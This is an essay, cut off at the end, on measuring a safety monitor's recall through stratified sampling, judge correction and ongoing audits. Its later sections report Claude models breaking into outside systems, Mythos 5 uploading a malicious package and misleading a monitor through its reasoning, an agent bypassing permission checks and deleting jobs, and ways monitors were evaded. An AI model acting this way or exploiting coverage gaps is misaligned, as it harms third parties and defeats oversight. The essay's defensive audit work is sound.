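Suppose a monitor scores a million conversations, and the developer sorts them into three bands by score. The monitor flags everything in the high band and nothing else. Assume for now that the judge is always right.

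| Band | Conversations | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Middle | 95,000 | 190 | 0.2% |
| Low | 900,000 | 90 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,280 | 0.128% |

The monitor's true recall is 1,000 out of 1,280, or 78%. The developer knows how many conversations each band contains, but not how many of them are harmful, and can afford 10,000 judge calls.

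### Uniform sampling

The simplest design gives every conversation the same chance of selection, here 1 in 100. The judge then finds about 13 harmful conversations on average, roughly 10 of them in the high band. If it finds 13, with 10 in the high band, the estimated recall is 77%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 95%. Nearly all of the 10,000 judge calls go to harmless conversations.

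How many calls would be enough? To estimate a small share p to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, a uniform sample needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.2² × p)

cases. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tried to reach this precision in a simulation. They built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments on news sites, about 6% of them toxic. Of the comments the filter let through, 4.1% were toxic, and by the formula it takes about 2,200 labels to estimate that share to within a fifth. In the million conversations, only 280 of the 995,000 unflagged ones are harmful. The formula gives about 340,000 calls, or about 250,000 after a correction for sampling such a large part of the traffic.

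### Sampling by score band

The developer can instead sample each band at its own rate, which makes each band a stratum. For example, the developer could spend 1,000 calls on the high band, 4,000 on the middle band and 5,000 on the low band.

| Band | Uniform: calls | Uniform: harmful found, on average | By band: calls | By band: harmful found, on average | By band: conversations each find represents |
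|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| Middle | 950 | 1.9 | 4,000 | 8 | 23.75 |
| Low | 9,000 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 180 |

The judge now finds about 208 harmful conversations instead of 13. Simply counting them would suggest a recall of 96%, because the developer sampled the high band so heavily. To correct for this, the developer divides each find by its chance of selection:

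estimated number of harmful conversations = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, where yᵢ is 1 if the judge calls conversation i harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the design selects that conversation. A harmful conversation from the high band had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so it counts as 5. One from the low band had a 1 in 180 chance, so it counts as 180. On average, the estimate is 200 × 5 + 8 × 23.75 + 0.5 × 180 = 1,280, the correct total. Cronin and Vickers weighted the biopsies in their scan example the same way to correct for verification bias.

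The gain in precision depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For the total number of harmful conversations, the standard error (the typical gap between an estimate and the truth) falls from about 356 with uniform sampling to 154. A uniform sample would need about 50,000 calls to match that. For recall, the standard error falls only from about 12 percentage points to 9, which a uniform sample could match with about 17,000 calls.

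Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low band, where the judge finds an average of 0.5 harmful conversations per sample. There is a 61% chance that it finds none, which gives an estimated recall of about 84%. There is a 30% chance that it finds one, which lowers the estimate by 11 points, to 73%.

The bands don't have to come from a good classifier. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor one makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people supply the final labels. A developer could even use a different model's scores to form the bands.

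### Dividing the calls among the bands

Neyman allocation is the division of calls that makes the standard error of the total as small as possible. It gives band h

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / Σₖ NₖSₖ

calls, where n is the total number of calls, Nₕ is the number of conversations in the band, and Sₕ measures how much the labels vary within it. For yes-or-no labels, Sₕ = √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), where pₕ is the share of the band that is harmful. A band deserves more calls if it is large or if its labels are mixed.

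In the example, Neyman allocation gives about 1,300 calls to the high band, 2,800 to the middle and 5,900 to the low. This would reduce the standard error of the total only from 154 to 149, so the original split was already close to the best. For recall, the best split is about 400 calls in the high band, 3,100 in the middle and 6,500 in the low, because recall depends more on an accurate count of the misses, none of which are in the high band.

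But the formula requires the harmful share of each band, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, regard Neyman allocation as generally infeasible for this reason. They give each stratum calls in proportion to its size, favour cases within it that are scored as likely errors, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On a set of handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 chosen at random. On another set of digits, however, favouring likely errors worked better without strata.

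When harm is rare, allocating judge calls in proportion to group size does little by itself to improve the recall estimate. In the example, the three groups get 50, 950 and 9,000 calls, the same as uniform sampling gives on average, and the standard error of recall stays above 11 points. The improvement has to come from sampling some conversations at a higher rate than others.

Wei and colleagues ran a pilot, labelling a fixed number of comments in each band to estimate the share that were harmful. They then used these estimates to divide the remaining labels among the bands, approximating Neyman allocation. With well-chosen settings, this saved up to half of the labels that uniform sampling needed. They recommend bands with equal numbers of comments, but not too many bands, because each one needs its own pilot.

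A pilot works less well when harm is very rare. If the developer labels 200 conversations from each band, they will almost certainly find no harmful ones in the low band. The estimated harmful share there is then zero, so the formula assigns the low band no further calls. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to each band's pilot. If the pilot also turns up no harmful conversations in the middle band, the low band gets about 88% of the calls instead of the ideal 59%, which is inefficient but much safer than ignoring that band.

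### Finding nothing in the low band

Finding no harmful conversations in 5,000 calls doesn't mean there are none. If a share p of the band is harmful, the chance that n random calls all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After n calls with no finds, the developer can be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n. With 5,000 calls the limit is 0.06%, and 0.06% of 900,000 is 540 conversations.

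If the developer knew the other two bands exactly, the highest recall they could guarantee would be 1,000 / (1,000 + 190 + 540), or about 58%, although the best estimate is 84% and the true recall is 78%. But the other bands are uncertain too. If the developer divides the 5% risk of error equally among the three bands, and the judge finds 200, 8 and 0 harmful conversations, the guarantee falls to about 44%.

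More judge calls raise the guaranteed recall slowly. With 50,000 calls in the low band alone, five times the original budget, the judge would find about five of the 90 harmful conversations there. The upper limit on harmful conversations in the band would then be about 190, and the guaranteed recall about 73%.

Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, describes a classifier that searches about 2.8 million pages of California police files for the notices that tell officers they are under investigation. About 2.6 million pages fall in its low band, with scores below 0.1. In a test set of 462 pages that people had checked, none of the pages in that band were notices, and Andrews suggests that a system could reject such pages automatically. But even if all 462 had been a random sample from the band, the rule of three would put the upper limit at nearly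 17,000 notices among the 2.6 million pages, about ten times the number of pages that score above 0.9. The test pages also weren't a random sample, because the project had picked pages with promising words and limited the number from each county. Andrews warns that the results don't describe the whole collection.

### Setting the threshold

A developer can use the same weighted sample to estimate how the monitor would perform at other thresholds. If the monitor also flagged the middle band, recall would rise from 78% to 93%, but the false-positive rate would rise from 0.4% to 9.9%. The developer would probably want a threshold within the middle band.

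Almost all of the 4,000 calls in the middle band go to harmless conversations and only about eight go to harmful ones, so the sample gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate at any such threshold but a poor estimate of recall. If a threshold flags four of those eight, the estimated recall is about 86%. But the true share of the band's harmful conversations above the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, so recall could be between about 80% and 91%.

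If the developer tries many thresholds on one sample and picks the best, its measured recall will tend to be too high, because that threshold probably did well partly by chance. The developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold on one half of the sample and measuring recall on the other, but each half then contains even fewer harmful conversations.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues wanted to accept a language model's verdict only when its confidence was high enough for people to agree with it at a chosen rate. They started with a very strict confidence threshold and used cases that people had labelled to calculate an upper limit on the disagreement rate. They loosened the threshold slightly each time the limit was below the rate they would tolerate, and kept the last threshold that passed. Because they fixed the order in advance and stopped at the first failure, they didn't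 need a further correction for testing many thresholds.

The upper limit makes a large difference. With a target of 90% agreement on which of two summaries is better, a system of three language models that used this method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while giving verdicts on 55.7% of cases. GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold chosen from the observed agreement alone, met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

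A developer could use the same procedure on a monitor, with the judge in place of the people. The guarantee would cover average agreement on the verdicts the developer accepts, but not recall, and it would hold only as long as future conversations come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the judge finds nothing harmful in 5,000 calls from the low band, the upper limit on disagreement there is 0.06%, the same as the rule of three gives. The developer can therefore certify at least 99.94% agreement in the low band even if the monitor's overall recall is as low as 58%.

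### Cases near the threshold

Developers collecting training labels often choose the cases on which a model is least confident. In *RED-CT*, Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024) had a large language model label a set of texts, then used experts' labels for the tenth on which it was least confident. They trained small classifiers on the results. For the largest of these, this method combined with soft labels did better than using experts' labels for a random tenth in all eight reported comparisons. They first selected the lowest-confidence cases overall, but in some tasks most of these belonged to one category, so they switched to the lowest-confidence tenth of each category.

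A monitor's uncertain cases are those with scores near the threshold. Labels there help train the monitor to place the boundary correctly, whereas a label on another obviously harmless recipe request would add very little. But these labels can't reveal harmful conversations that the monitor confidently scores as harmless. If the developer in the example uses every judge call on the high and middle bands, the estimated recall approaches 1,000 / 1,190, or 84%, however many calls the developer makes. The estimate would still be 84% if the low band held 900 harmful conversations instead of 90, although the true recall would then be 48%.

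Every conversation needs a nonzero chance of selection, because the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by that chance and no weight can make up for conversations that the design could never select. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on testing classifiers on rare categories, makes the same requirement and notes that scores for such categories are often poorly calibrated. A score near zero is therefore not a good enough reason to exclude a conversation.

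A tiny chance of selection isn't much better than none. If the low band got only nine of the 10,000 calls, each conversation in it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but nearly every sample would contain no harmful conversations from the low band, and a rare one would contain a single harmful conversation that counted as 100,000.

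A developer can use one sample both to retrain the monitor and to test it by choosing more cases near the threshold, sampling the rest at a reasonable rate, and recording each case's chance of selection. But labels used for retraining are no longer a fair test of the monitor, so testing the new version requires labels on new cases.

### Signals other than the monitor's score

A monitor's score is a poor guide to its confident mistakes. A second monitor that makes different errors can be a better one. Suppose the second monitor flags 9,000 of the 900,000 conversations in the low band, including 60 of the 90 harmful ones. The developer spends 1,000 of the low band's 5,000 judge calls on the flagged conversations and the other 4,000 on the rest of the band. On average, the judge now finds about seven harmful conversations instead of 0.5, and the standard error of the low band's total falls from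 about 127 to 85. The developer can also use several of the first monitor's confident misses in training.

However, the guarantee is weaker because the judge labels fewer of the remaining 891,000 conversations. If it finds no harmful ones among those it labels, the rule of three still allows up to 668 in the full 891,000. A second monitor can reveal misses, but the developer can bound the number that both monitors miss only by having the judge label conversations that neither flags.

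*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, called a surrogate, to choose which cases to label. The ideal design would select cases in proportion to their loss, but the loss is unknown until a case is labelled, so the surrogate is used to estimate it. When the goal is to measure accuracy, the chance of selecting a case is proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the tested model is wrong. If the surrogate gives one unflagged conversation a 30% chance of being harmful and another a 0.1% chance, the first is 300 times as likely to go to the judge.

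They select cases one at a time without replacement. With N cases and M labels, the mth label gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

where qₘ is the chance of choosing that case at that step. If the choice is uniform, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is exactly 1. If a case was ten times as likely to be chosen as under a uniform choice, and M is small compared with N, its weight is about 0.1. These weights make the estimate unbiased. Kossen and colleagues also give every case a minimum chance of selection, so that a badly wrong surrogate can't produce enormous weights.

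In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. One test evaluated a network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. Selecting cases by that network's own uncertainty gave worse results than selecting them at random. The best surrogate in that test was a random forest, a simpler model that needs less compute. It made different mistakes from the network, so it could be used to find cases that the network got confidently wrong.

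Active testing needs some adjustment before it can measure recall. In the example, 4,000 of the monitor's 4,280 errors are false alarms in the high band. A surrogate that looks for errors of any kind would send many of these false alarms to the judge, so the developer should define the loss to count only misses. The tests also used ordinary image datasets, where errors were much more common than harmful conversations are in real traffic.

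Topic and severity can also guide the choice of cases. A developer who wants to know the monitor's recall on bioweapons requests can use a topic classifier to find relevant conversations and sample them heavily, while still sampling some that the classifier didn't pick. If a miss in one group would do ten times as much harm as a miss in the others, applying Neyman's formula to total harm instead of the number of misses gives that group ten times as many judge calls, relative to the other groups, as it would get if all misses counted equally.

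### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small number of trusted labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set of cases. It averages the predictions over all the cases, then subtracts their average error on the labelled ones (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). To show that more than a fifth of the galaxies in a large image collection had spiral arms, the researchers needed 189 human labels with a model's predictions and 449 without them.

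The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, though an extension allows for some specific kinds of shift. It also assumes that the model hasn't learned from the labelled cases. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and to correct it makes the intervals too narrow. A developer would make this mistake by training a monitor on the judge's verdicts and then using the same verdicts to correct the monitor's count.

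If the predictions are poor, the method can give a wider interval than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with an adjustable weight λ on the predictions. For a simple average, the estimate is

average label + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction over labelled cases)

The original method sets λ to 1, and setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions.

For measuring rare harm, choosing the right cases to label helps much more than combining the judge's labels with the monitor's verdicts. Suppose the judge labels a uniform sample of 10,000 of the million conversations, and the predictions are the monitor's verdicts. The monitor flags 5,000 conversations, and the correction subtracts about 3,720 on average, leaving 1,280. But the correction is very noisy, because the monitor and the judge disagree on 4,280 conversations, more than three times as many as are harmful. With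 λ at 1, the standard error of the total is about 650, worse than the 356 from using the judge's labels alone. The best λ is about 0.2, which counts each flag as a fifth of a harmful conversation, in line with the 20% of flags that are correct. The standard error is then about 330, still more than twice the 154 that the developer got by sampling the bands at different rates.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

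So far the judge has always been right. When the judge is a language model, a developer can have people check some of its verdicts and use the results to correct the rest. The standard correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. If the judge labels a share p of conversations harmful, the corrected share is

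θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the judge's recall and q₀ is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly labels harmless.

Suppose the judge catches 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. If it ran on all million conversations, it would flag about 1,715, including 499 harmless ones. The formula corrects this count to 1,280, the true number of harmful conversations. But if the developer believes the judge's false-positive rate is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the formula gives 754. Measuring that rate to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 190,000 human labels.

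In the 5,000 calls on the low band, this judge would wrongly flag two or three conversations, and each would count as 180. People can deal with these false alarms with less effort by reading every conversation the judge flags in that sample, which would take a few minutes. To find the judge's misses, they also have to read some of the conversations it passed.

Lee and colleagues also asked when the correction is worth using, since a developer could instead have people label the same number of randomly chosen conversations and not use a judge. On a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human labels alone, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. When harm is rare, a judge must be very accurate. At the example's base rate,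 a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless conversations would have to misjudge fewer than roughly 0.13% of them.

Prediction-powered inference can also correct a judge, with the judge's verdicts as the predictions and people's verdicts as the labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the sample is large and the human-labelled cases are a random subset. Lee and colleagues note that the method becomes biased when the proportion of positive (here, harmful) cases differs between the labelled set and the rest. Safety test sets are often half harmful, so this would be a serious problem for a developer who used one as the labelled set without reweighting it. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the proportions to differ, but it requires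 the judge to have the same error rate on harmful cases in both sets, and likewise on harmless cases.

A judge's accuracy can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. If a developer corrects for the judge's errors on one model using errors measured on another, the bias from the mismatch grows in proportion to 1/J. In one comparison, sharing a correction this way ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

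A judge's error rates could also differ between score bands. It may catch 95% of the harmful conversations in the high band but only 60% of those in the low band, which are probably less blatant. If the judge then finds no harmful conversations in the 5,000 calls on the low band, the upper limit on harmful conversations there is 540 / 0.6, or 900, and the guaranteed recall falls from 58% to 48%.

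### Why these methods don't cover an adaptive attacker

A random sample can describe past traffic correctly even if attackers wrote some of it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator works wherever the million conversations came from, as long as each one's chance of selection is known and the labels are correct. But the estimate applies only to those conversations, and it may not hold for later traffic because attackers can change what they send.

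If someone finds a way to phrase harmful requests so that they score in the low band, and 500 such requests arrive the next day in otherwise identical traffic, recall drops from 78% to 56%. No one could have predicted the drop from the previous day's sample. The methods that extend a result to new conversations all assume that something stays the same. For prediction-powered inference, it is the distribution of cases or the way that distribution shifts. For the Rogan–Gladen correction, it is the judge's error rates, and for the guarantee of Jung and colleagues, it is the distribution the labelled cases came from. An attacker who searches for the monitor's mistakes deliberately changes the distribution of cases, and one who also searches for the judge's mistakes changes the judge's error rates.

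Sampling is also unlikely to catch an individual attacker. At the rates in the example, a conversation in the low band has a 1 in 180 chance of reaching the judge, so if someone sends ten harmful requests that land there, there is about a 95% chance that none of them reaches the judge. If the disguise also fools the judge, it will label any that do reach it as harmless.

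## Auditing a monitor in use

When developers calibrate a monitor, they measure how it performs on traffic from one period, with one version of the guarded model and one version of the judge. After launch, users make new kinds of requests, developers replace the model or the judge, and attackers change their methods. An audit repeats the measurement while the monitor is in use, and each of these changes calls for a different check.

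### Changes in traffic and attacks

Repeating the random sample regularly detects changes in traffic. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the judge labelled 5,000 from the low band and found 0.5 harmful ones on average. Suppose the developer repeats this every day, and then 500 harmful requests a day start to arrive, disguised so that they all fall in the low band. The number of flags doesn't change, so the developer can't detect the new requests from the review queue. But the average number of harmful conversations the judge finds rises to 3.3 a day. If the developer investigates on any day when the judge finds three or more, it has a 64% chance of noticing the change on the first day and an 87% chance by the second, with a false alarm about once in 70 days. This works only if the judge still labels the disguised requests as harmful.

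A random sample will rarely catch an attacker who sends only a few requests. To keep up with new methods, developers can plant test cases. They use test accounts to send the live system requests that they know are harmful, disguised in the latest ways. Fifty planted cases provide 50 harmful examples, while 5,000 random calls in the low band will probably provide one or none. Because developers know the right answers, planted cases can also expose errors that the monitor shares with the judge. However, they measure recall only on disguises that someone has thought of, and they stop being a fair test once developers train the monitor on them.

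Planted cases also test what happens after the monitor gives its score. The system has to record the flag and put it in the queue, and a reviewer has to act on it. Anthropic's experiment examined this last step, and most of its 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command.

### Replacing the guarded model

Updating a model can invalidate its probe, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run, so the failure is obvious. An update that keeps the same number is more dangerous, because the old probe still produces scores that look normal. If the update lowers every raw score (logit) by 1, a conversation that used to score 0.5 now scores 0.27, and borderline attacks fall below the threshold. The developer can correct this uniform shift by changing one number. If the update changes which activations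 carry the relevant information, the probe needs retraining.

Before launch, the developer can run stored, labelled conversations through the new model and check the probe's scores. But the old model wrote the answers in those conversations, so to test a monitor that screens answers, the developer also needs answers from the new model, labelled by the judge.

The next check is a trial run, like Anthropic's in December 2025, in which the new monitor scores live traffic but blocks nothing. The developer can then estimate how many users the monitor would block and compare its verdicts with the old monitor's case by case. To measure recall, the developer also needs the judge to label some unflagged conversations.

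### Replacing the judge

A judge update can change a monitor's measured recall even if the monitor is as good as before. Suppose a stricter judge calls two more of the 5,000 low-band conversations harmful. Each represents 180 conversations, so the estimated number of harmful conversations rises from 1,280 to 1,640, and estimated recall falls from 78% to 61%.

To separate the two explanations, the developer can keep a fixed set of conversations and have both the old and new judges label it. Suppose the set has 2,000 conversations, of which the old judge flags 200 and the new one 230, with 190 in common. The totals differ by only 30, but the labels differ on 50 conversations, 40 flagged only by the new judge and 10 only by the old one. People can read those 50 to find out which labels are right, along with a sample of the rest in case both judges are wrong. It also helps to run the old judge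 twice, because a language model can label the same conversation differently each time, so some of the 50 differences may be noise.

The developer has to do this before the old judge becomes unavailable, which can happen at short notice if another company hosts it. The fixed set should also include plenty of low-scoring conversations, where a small change in the judge has the largest effect on recall. The set can't replace the continuing sample because it contains no newer traffic.

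### Bioweapon classifiers that were off

All of these checks require the monitor to be running. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses that for eleven months the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there were no recorded flags to review.

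Anthropic went back to the transcripts and prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every human turn for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations were potentially dual-use.

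Reading the 62 shows how often Sonnet 5's flags in that group were right, but not how many harmful conversations it missed. To estimate that number, Anthropic would need to know Sonnet 5's recall on this kind of traffic. If Sonnet 5 catches half of such conversations and its misses are independent, the chance that it would miss all of five harmful conversations is only 3%. But a contractor who used the same successful disguise every time could have had hundreds of harmful conversations without being flagged. Sonnet 5 also read only the human turns, so it could have missed innocent-looking questions that drew harmful answers.

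A random sample of unflagged exchanges wouldn't settle the matter either. If people read 3,000 of them and found nothing harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share would still be 0.1%, or 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges. Planting known harmful requests among contractor transcripts and running the same Sonnet 5 prompt over them would be more informative, because it would measure recall directly, at least for known kinds of request.

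Finding nothing in 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts is compatible with about 34 bad ones among the 378. The transcripts deserve more suspicion than the small sample alone warrants, because even a careful reader might not recognise a bad one. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. That person's requests would have looked like ordinary work, since the text wouldn't reveal why they were asking.

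Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument doesn't depend on Sonnet 5's recall, but it would be stronger with a count of each contractor's biology conversations, because someone could spread a long project over many short ones.

Developers could have found the problem much sooner by comparing the number of exchanges that each platform served with the number that the monitor scored, which here would have been zero. Sending one planted request a week through each platform would also have exposed it. A random sample of the monitor's own records would not have helped, because the missing traffic wasn't in them, so the sample has to come from a record of everything the model served.

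### A search that missed some transcripts

Anthropic's second audit began with a search for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that should have been cut off from it. On July 30, 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on an AI agent to search for relevant material, and that this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access.

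In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff found the set that the first search had left out. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems in January 2026. Nobody had improved the monitor or lowered a threshold between the first search and this discovery.

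Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A first-stage scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

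The count stayed at four after the wider scan, which covered much more activity. The scan found all four known incidents, but that result is compatible with a true recall as low as about 47%, and the researchers already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude would not have reviewed a run that reached the internet without leaving any of the signs the first stage looked for.

The missing transcripts were a gap in coverage, which is different from a monitor's miss. In a miss, the monitor examines a harmful case and scores it too low, so a better monitor or a lower threshold might catch it. In a coverage gap, the monitor never examines the case, and improving the monitor does nothing. The two combine as

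share of harmful cases caught = coverage × recall

where coverage is the share of harmful cases that the monitor examines, and recall is its recall on those cases. A monitor with 95% recall that examines 80% of harmful cases catches 76% of them. A developer usually knows only what share of all traffic the monitor examines, and this can be much higher than its share of the harmful cases if those cluster in the part it doesn't see.

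Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through monitors it uses elsewhere and found a miss by one of them, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a filter. This monitor is offline, meaning it reads transcripts after the fact and can't block anything. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while stating in its reasoning that the internet it could see was a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%.

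The same monitor caught the other two incidents, although it would probably have missed one of them if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm. The monitor from Claude Code's auto mode made different mistakes. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the actions in an incident that the offline monitor caught. Three incidents are too few to estimate either monitor's recall, but they show why a developer should replay every real incident through every monitor. Anthropic's newest blocking monitors reliably catch all of this behaviour, but that is less impressive because the company built them after the incidents to detect it.

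### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

The Risk Report also describes how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that its own staff use. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the sampling rates for mid-July 2026. One monitor reads only the model's responses, including its reasoning, and another also reads the prompts.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---:|
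| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Responses | 100% |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Responses | 5% |
| Possibly impactful actions, from the most common coding-agent software | Prompts and responses | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and responses | 0.2% |
| Traffic of any kind | Prompts and responses | 0.02%, not consistently |

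Anything the first monitor flags goes to the second. Another stage removes common kinds of false alarm. Researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. Some uses unrelated to coding are left out.

These rates put most of the effort where an agent could do the most damage, much as a developer would sample different bands of a monitor's scores at different rates. The protection a low rate gives depends on whether the system samples whole runs or single steps. If it samples whole runs at 0.2%, a harmful run has a 1 in 500 chance of being selected. If it samples single steps at that rate, the monitor has an 86% chance of reading at least one step of a 1,000-step run, but that step may look harmless on its own.

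thezvi objects to leaving any kind of activity out completely and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. The statistical case for this is the same as for sampling low-scoring conversations. There is a further reason when the monitored system is itself capable, because an agent might work out which of its activities nobody checks.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes an incident involving such a gap. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

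According to thezvi, the system's later filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the true positives. A reduction that large would turn 9,250 false alarms a week into 50, so some filter is clearly necessary if people are to read what remains. Losing true positives at random would be tolerable for behaviour that recurs often, because another instance would get through, but the losses would matter far more if the filter always discarded the same kind of case.

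A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of an AI model and trying to defeat the monitoring. METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) states that the researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. It concludes that defeating them would be very hard for current models. That conclusion depends on models reasoning candidly in text that monitors can read, and in the Mythos 5 replay the model's reasoning misled the monitor.

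Reviewers can also mistake correct flags for false positives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened with some training environments, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The post also acknowledges that the company's monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

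### Who should hold the audit sample

The team that tunes a monitor shouldn't hold the sample that tests it. If the team sees which audited cases the monitor got wrong, it will fix those cases, even with no intent to cheat, and the next measurement will overstate the monitor's accuracy. A separate group can draw the sample, keep the labels, and report only totals until it retires the cases. Planted cases also lose their value if reviewers know which ones they are.

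Outside reviewers are more independent than a separate group inside the company, but how much they can find out and publish depends on their contract. METR's two reviews of the August Risk Report had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the report itself. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also used extensive non-public data supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

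The second arrangement is better for readers because, under a veto, outsiders can't tell how many critical reviews were never published, even if the published ones are accurate. METR did not receive a random sample of conversations to label in either review, and an outsider would need one to estimate a monitor's recall independently.

Anthropic also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft report, with access to internal documents and messages. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the model found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and that Anthropic published the criticism. A model can read far more internal material than an outside reviewer could in the same time, but it may share blind spots with the Claude models that do the monitoring.

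Privacy limits what any of these reviewers can do. Almost all the conversations in a random sample come from people who have done nothing wrong. A language model judge reduces the intrusion, since people then need to read only the conversations it flags and a small sample of the others to check for misses. The developer can remove names and account details before anyone reads the conversations, although this may also remove the context that shows whether a request is dangerous. An outside auditor could choose the sample and receive the verdicts without taking copies of the text.

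How long a company keeps conversations also limits what an audit can cover. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer that it kept none, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Thirty days is short for an audit. Anthropic could examine eleven months of contractor exchanges because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have reviewed only the last month. The developer of any system with such a limit has to find coverage gaps within that time.

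### What a published audit should state

To judge a recall figure, readers need to know how the developer chose the cases, which judge labelled them, how errors differ between groups, and how uncertain the estimates are. The table shows what an audit of the million conversations might report. The planted cases are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Traffic covered | All conversations on one day, except those of customers whose data the developer may not keep |
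| Sampling rule | 1,000 of 5,000 in the high band, 4,000 of 95,000 in the middle, 5,000 of 900,000 in the low |
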